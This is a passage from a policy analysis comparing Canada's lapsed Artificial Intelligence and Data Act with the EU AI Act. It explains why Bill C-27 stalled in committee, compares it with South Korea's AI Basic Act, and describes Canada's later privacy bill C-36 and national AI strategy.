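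| Standards | No legal presumption of compliance | Following harmonised standards creates a presumption |
| Regulator | Commissioner within ISED investigates; minister gives orders | National authorities; AI Office for general-purpose models and some systems |
| Public-sector use | Federal institutions exempt; their commercial suppliers covered | Public bodies covered; military, defence and national security uses exempt |
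| Remedies for individuals | None in AIDA | Complaint to an authority; explanation of certain decisions |
| Maximum corporate fines | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaches of duty; C$25 million or 5% for crimes | €35 million or 7% for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

Both the Canadian bill and the EU Act generally apply the higher of the two amounts, though the EU applies the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. The top European rate, also given in *Chapter II*, an online guide to the bans, has no direct Canadian equivalent because the bill banned no practice as such.

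### What the missing parts did in Europe

The EU bans some uses of AI outright instead of leaving their risks to be managed case by case. Using AI to read emotions at work is illegal there except for medical or safety reasons. AIDA would have put it in the biometric class, and an employer could have used it after taking measures to reduce the risks. The bill's three crimes would not have filled this gap, since they required illegally obtained data, or intent or recklessness followed by actual harm. Canadian privacy law covers some of what the EU bans. In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI had broken the law by scraping images of people's faces from the internet. But Canada had no general equivalent to the EU's ban on social scoring.

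The EU also gives the executive less power over its bans. Smuha (2025) notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Commission can update the high-risk annexes but not the list of prohibited practices.

AIDA also lacked the harmonised standards that let EU firms check whether they meet broad requirements before selling. Canada planned to base its regulations on international standards, which could have worked as a substitute but would have done little to help Canadian exporters in Europe. A Toronto vendor that met every AIDA requirement would still have had to complete the EU's own assessment before selling there, although similar duties might have let it reuse some of its documents. The EU Act allows assessment bodies in countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU to do such work, but AIDA provided for no comparable bodies.

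Canada had existing product regulators, so AIDA left out medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews before sale. It also dropped autonomous driving, which the companion document had named as a concern but which motor vehicle safety law could cover. The EU instead adds its AI requirements to many product laws, but it has since found some of the overlap excessive and moved towards the Canadian position on this point. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws protect people equally well, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties there.

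The EU Act places duties directly on public bodies that use high-risk systems, including a duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights. AIDA's last two classes would have reached the companies selling software to police and courts. But a police force running that software itself would probably not have been acting in the course of trade, so nobody would have had the operator's duties to supervise it and publish a description. The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal policy for federal departments and does not bind municipal police or provincial courts.

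AIDA's lack of individual remedies looks less serious alongside the privacy act proposed in the same bill, C-27, which would have let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affected them. However, the privacy act covered employees and job applicants only in federally regulated industries, so an applicant to an Ontario shop could not have asked for an explanation under that act or complained under AIDA.

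### How business and critics responded

Some of the demand for alignment came from business. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reported that companies had stressed the cost of dealing with definitions and standards that differed between countries. But they did not necessarily want the European law. The Canadian Bankers Association's *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024) supported the government's aims and asked for a flexible, risk-based framework consistent with the OECD's non-binding principles.

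Industry groups also objected, with good reason, to the breadth of the "services" class. Read literally, it could cover an app that decides which of a hair salon's customers get a discount. The EU's list covers only essential services and exempts some systems that do only minor tasks. The Canadian department answered that low-risk uses within a class would need correspondingly little mitigation, but a small firm would have needed the regulations to know how much.

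*Government proposals to amend AIDA* (Sookman, 2023) found that the outline Champagne had sent in October did little to restore Parliament's role. The full text largely supports this finding. It settled which uses were high-impact, but six of the eight requirements that a provider had to meet before selling a high-impact system still referred directly to regulations. The EU Act also leaves technical detail for later, but it sets out the main requirements in the law itself.

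In committee testimony published by openparliament.ca, the researcher Christelle Tessono said that the European thresholds were stronger and pointed to the EU's explicit list of unacceptable systems. Brandusescu and Sieber, writing after the bill had lapsed, still counted ISED's double role of promoting and regulating AI among its basic faults. Scassa's earlier objection that individuals could not file a complaint also applied to the amended text. These critics wanted some of the protections that the EU had and AIDA lacked.

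### Whether "transplant" fits

Even if the Commission had never published its 2021 proposal, Canadian officials could have written most of the 2022 text using the OECD's definition, Canada's own human rights law, the fines from its privacy bill and its habit of leaving detail to regulations. Without the proposal, they might not have thought of an AI statute so early, and the general idea of sorting systems by risk may owe something to Brussels, but that is influence on the agenda more than a transplant of rules.

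Without the EU Act, the amendments on marketing, modified systems and accountability would probably have looked different, and the minister gave alignment with it as a reason for them. "Transplant" is a fair word for these provisions, though Canada changed each of them. AIDA as a whole is more accurately described as a Canadian framework law with some European parts, most of them added late. It never included the EU's bans, its system of conformity assessment or its direct duties on public bodies.

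## Why the bill died and what Canada did next

The House of Commons industry committee never voted on any part of AIDA, including the amendments that would have moved it closer to European law. The committee began its clause-by-clause review with the privacy act at the front of Bill C-27 and was still working on that act when the parliamentary session ended.

### How far the committee got

Most of these dates come from Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024).

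| Period | Progress of Bill C-27 |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2022 to 24 April 2023 | The House takes ten months to get from first reading to the second-reading vote |
| 24 April to 26 September 2023 | The committee has not yet started its study |
| 26 September 2023 to 14 February 2024 | The committee hears witnesses |
| 8 April to 29 May 2024 | Clause-by-clause review |
| 29 May to mid-September 2024 | Pause over the summer |
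| Mid-September to 26 September 2024 | Review resumes, on the same amendment as before |
| 26 September 2024 to 6 January 2025 | No further progress |

In 31 meetings on the bill, the committee heard 69 witnesses, including 20 from industry, 18 scholars and 17 lawyers. By November 2024 it had considered 11 amendments. Brian Masse, the committee's member from the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), said in debate that there were over 240 in total (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #386*, 2024).

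The bill stalled in committee at a Conservative amendment to clause 2, which contained the entire privacy act. The government wanted a new tribunal to impose privacy fines and hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. The amendment, printed in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024), would have let the commissioner impose the fines directly, subject to review by the courts. The Liberals had a minority government, and all three opposition parties on the committee disliked the tribunal. Together they had six votes to the Liberals' five, so they could probably have removed it in a vote. Liberal members who wanted to save the tribunal therefore had a good reason to delay the vote by prolonging the debate.

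Committee members disagreed about whether this was deliberate. In the transcript of the 26 September meeting (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 136*, 2024), the Conservative Rick Perkins accused the Liberals of filibustering this one amendment for five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings. Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, replied that he had been asking officials for clarification, but agreed that the committee had reached an "impasse". Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois said it was "everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time", as he thought all sides were blocking the bill for their own reasons.

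The Conservatives also used up time. At that meeting they brought motions on a clean-technology fund, electric vehicles and who was to blame for the delay. The two officials who had come to answer questions about the bill were not asked any. A week earlier, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Garon said he suspected that a Conservative motion on loans to young entrepreneurs was meant to delay the committee's work.

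On 23 September the members agreed unanimously to set the bill aside for a study of credit cards and return to it on 21 October, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The government was to use the break to negotiate. On 21 October the committee was still hearing testimony about credit card balances, from the credit-reporting company Equifax (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #140 for Industry, Science and Technology*). A month later Masse asked "where the hell are the amendments from the government", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 146* (2024). That day the committee confirmed that the bill would wait until at least February 2025. A shortage of meetings did not cause the delay, since the committee met 16 times between the end of September and Christmas, according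 to openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024* (2024).

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. The House could have agreed to revive the bill in the next session at the stage it had reached, but Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, called an election on 23 March, the day before that session was due to open. These events explain when the bill died, but not why it was still in committee 20 months after second reading.

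### What held it up

Much of the delay in 2024 came from tying AIDA to the privacy act, which was held up by a dispute over who should impose privacy fines. MPs tried several times to separate them. In June 2023, the Conservatives proposed splitting the bill into three (openparliament.ca). A motion in May 2024 would have let the privacy act go ahead without the tribunal or AIDA (openparliament.ca), and on 10 December 2024 Masse moved to detach AIDA alone. He said that the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and many civil-society groups supported a split. The government refused, and Kevin Lamoureux argued on its behalf that a split could prevent one part from passing.

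He was probably right, and AIDA was the part at risk. Masse wanted to rescue the privacy reform, and he had told the committee in September that there was probably no time left to get the AI part through the Senate. Joining the bills had slowed AIDA down, but by 2024 it was also the main reason AIDA was still on the agenda. An early split might have helped more, although the same committee would presumably have had to study both bills. Gowling WLG (2025), a law firm that followed the study closely, reported a "pervasive sense" that the combination had hindered progress.

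AIDA was also partly responsible for the bill's failure. Perkins said in November 2024 that the opposition parties required changes to both the tribunal and the AI part before they would let the bill proceed. Harms from AI came up in 65% of the committee's meetings, while the tribunal came up in 60%. A deal on the tribunal alone might simply have shifted the dispute to AIDA.

Another explanation is that the government consulted too little and too late. Brandusescu and Sieber find that it held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it. Afterwards, ISED held over 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, nine of them with civil society, according to a count they take from Andrew Clement, a critic of the bill. That is lopsided, though the count doesn't show whom officials listened to. ISED gave the committee a list of the meetings in November 2023. Ten months later, an MP was still asking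 for the dates, attendees' names and subjects discussed, in a written question published on openparliament.ca.

The groups that had been left out organised, and in April 2024 more than 20 organisations and 34 individuals asked the minister to send AIDA back for public consultation and redrafting. The signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian section and the right-leaning Macdonald-Laurier Institute, two groups that seldom sign the same letter. Brandusescu and Sieber conclude that failings such as this exclusion delayed the act until it died. The committee's records support only part of that claim. The critics gave opposition MPs arguments and probably lengthened the hearings, but MPs were also still fighting in 2024 over the tribunal, which had been in the government's privacy plans since 2020, and more consultation on AIDA would not have settled that dispute.

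The government also rewrote the bill while the committee was studying it. Champagne announced amendments at the first hearing, on 26 September 2023, without supplying their wording, and two days later the committee voted to demand it. The text for the privacy act arrived on 20 October and the text for AIDA on 28 November. Witnesses who appeared before then had to comment on a version of AIDA that the government already planned to replace. This was a poor use of expert testimony, but it took up only about two months out of 20. Changes that the government promised in autumn 2024 but never delivered probably did more damage, because the committee had stopped work to wait for them.

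AIDA's dependence on future regulations made some of this distrust worse. In a speech published on openparliament.ca, a Conservative MP warned that the government could use its proposed powers over how social media platforms rank content for much more than reducing bias. The MP claimed that ISED's top official had told business leaders that the aim was to tackle misinformation. The objection concerned the only class of high-impact systems with no counterpart in the EU's AI Act. The committee might have narrowed these powers if it had reached them, so nobody can say whether the reliance on future regulations would have stopped the bill.

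I have left the European explanation until late because the evidence for it is thinnest.

In the debates of autumn 2024, MPs who mentioned Europe mostly wanted Canada to adopt more of its approach. The Bloc's René Villemure called European legislation "the gold standard" and complained that Bill C-27 did not follow it closely enough. Clement, whom Masse quoted in the House, wanted the government to look to the EU's AI Act when it redrafted AIDA. There was some friction with the provinces over privacy, where Garon wanted the federal rules to fit with Quebec's law. MPs might also have raised provincial powers over AI if they had got as far as AIDA. By then Canada was under less pressure from Europe to hurry, because in January 2024 the European Commission had finished its review of Canadian privacy law and left Canada's "adequate" status in place.

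The turn towards competitiveness and relations with the United States came too late to explain the delay. The review had stalled by the end of May 2024, more than five months before Donald Trump won his second term. The trade conflict that followed in 2025 better explains why the next government did not bring AIDA back.

On this evidence, the bill was late mainly because a minority government had tied AIDA to a tribunal it lacked the votes to keep, and did not compromise in time. AIDA's weaknesses gave the opposition little reason to help.

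### Other lapsed bills, and South Korea

Many other government bills lapsed on the same day, including Bill C-63, on online harms, which had not finished second reading. Lamoureux blamed a Conservative filibuster that had occupied the House for seven or eight weeks by 10 December. The filibuster would have threatened Bill C-27 even if the committee had finished with it. Bill C-11, which covered privacy but not AI, had already lapsed in 2021. Because Canadian digital bills often fail, the failure of Bill C-27 is weak evidence against borrowing from the EU.

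Bill C-26, on cybersecurity, is a more useful comparison because the government tabled it two days before Bill C-27. The Commons passed it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December with an amendment. When the session ended, it needed only the Commons' agreement to that amendment. Its progress suggests that Bill C-27 had problems besides a lack of time.

South Korea passed a broad AI law at about the same time, in worse political conditions. Its National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. Just over three weeks earlier the president had declared martial law, and the Assembly had since impeached him. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

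Like the EU's law, the Korean law regulates by risk, requires providers to label AI-generated content and makes some foreign companies appoint a local representative. But it bans no practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. It uses AIDA's term "high-impact", though its drafters may not have taken the term from Canada. Unlike AIDA as introduced in 2022, it lists the main high-impact areas in the statute, such as health care, hiring and loan decisions, and lets the government add others by decree.

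The Korean bill passed even though it shares some of the faults that critics found in AIDA. It leaves much of the detail to decrees, and the ministry that enforces it also promotes the industry. How legislators handled the two bills probably matters more. Earlier Korean AI bills had lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly merged 19 proposals from different parties into one bill, which dealt only with AI and combined the new duties with support for the industry, so both main parties had reason to support it. South Korea also has a single legislative chamber and no provinces with powers like Canada's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coalition-building from that of simpler institutions.

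### What replaced AIDA

Carney won the April 2025 election and made Evan Solomon, a former journalist, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence. In a speech that June, Solomon said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. He did not reintroduce AIDA. In October 2025 the government held a 30-day public consultation on a new national AI strategy, a step it had skipped before tabling AIDA. It released the strategy in June 2026. As a policy document, the strategy can direct public spending and announce future laws, but it can't require companies to test their software.

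The main legislation so far is a privacy bill, C-36, which Solomon tabled on 15 June 2026, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). It would replace PIPEDA and give people rights concerning automated decisions, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. Geist estimates that it will not take effect until about 2030. Gowling WLG, in *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026), expected the government to consult over the summer and Parliament to take up the bill in earnest after returning on 21 September. The bill had not passed by 19 September, when Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) described the autumn session as decisive for it.

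Bill C-36 separates privacy from AI regulation, as the opposition had wanted, but it also reopens the argument about the Privacy Commissioner. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), a Canadian digital-rights campaign page, objects that the bill would move private-sector enforcement from the commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission. Cabinet would appoint the commission's members, and the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. OpenMedia is campaigning against this part of the bill and is hardly neutral, but the conflict of interest it describes is close to the one critics saw in ISED's control of AIDA. The proposed commission would enforce privacy law, a much narrower job than AIDA gave its commissioner.

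Most of AIDA's functions had no federal successor as of autumn 2026:

| What AIDA would have provided | Federal position |
|---|---|
| Duty to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems | No general duty |
| Duty to look for biased output before anyone complains | No general duty; human rights law applies once discrimination occurs |
| Public descriptions of systems and reports of harm | No general duty for AI |
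| Orders to stop using a dangerous system | Powers in particular sectors, such as Health Canada's over medical devices |
| Rules for general-purpose systems (2023 amendments) | A voluntary code for generative AI, from September 2023 |
| Crime of building AI with illegally obtained personal data | No equivalent AI crime; privacy law covers some of the same conduct |
| AI and Data Commissioner | No equivalent; the Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, studies risks but cannot give orders |

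Bill C-36 would fill few of these gaps, because a privacy law covers how organisations handle personal information. An AI system can injure someone, or give bad advice to thousands of people, without breaking any privacy rule. The bill's rights over automated decisions overlap with AIDA's aim of preventing unfair treatment, but they continue part of the old privacy act more than they replace AIDA.

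Little has changed federally since 2022 for the Toronto vendor of hiring software, which still has no duty under a federal AI law to check whether its rankings are biased. The provinces have done more. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more employees to say in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. An applicant to the retail chain's Ontario shops can now learn that software may rank her. AIDA would not have required the vendor or the chain to tell her this.
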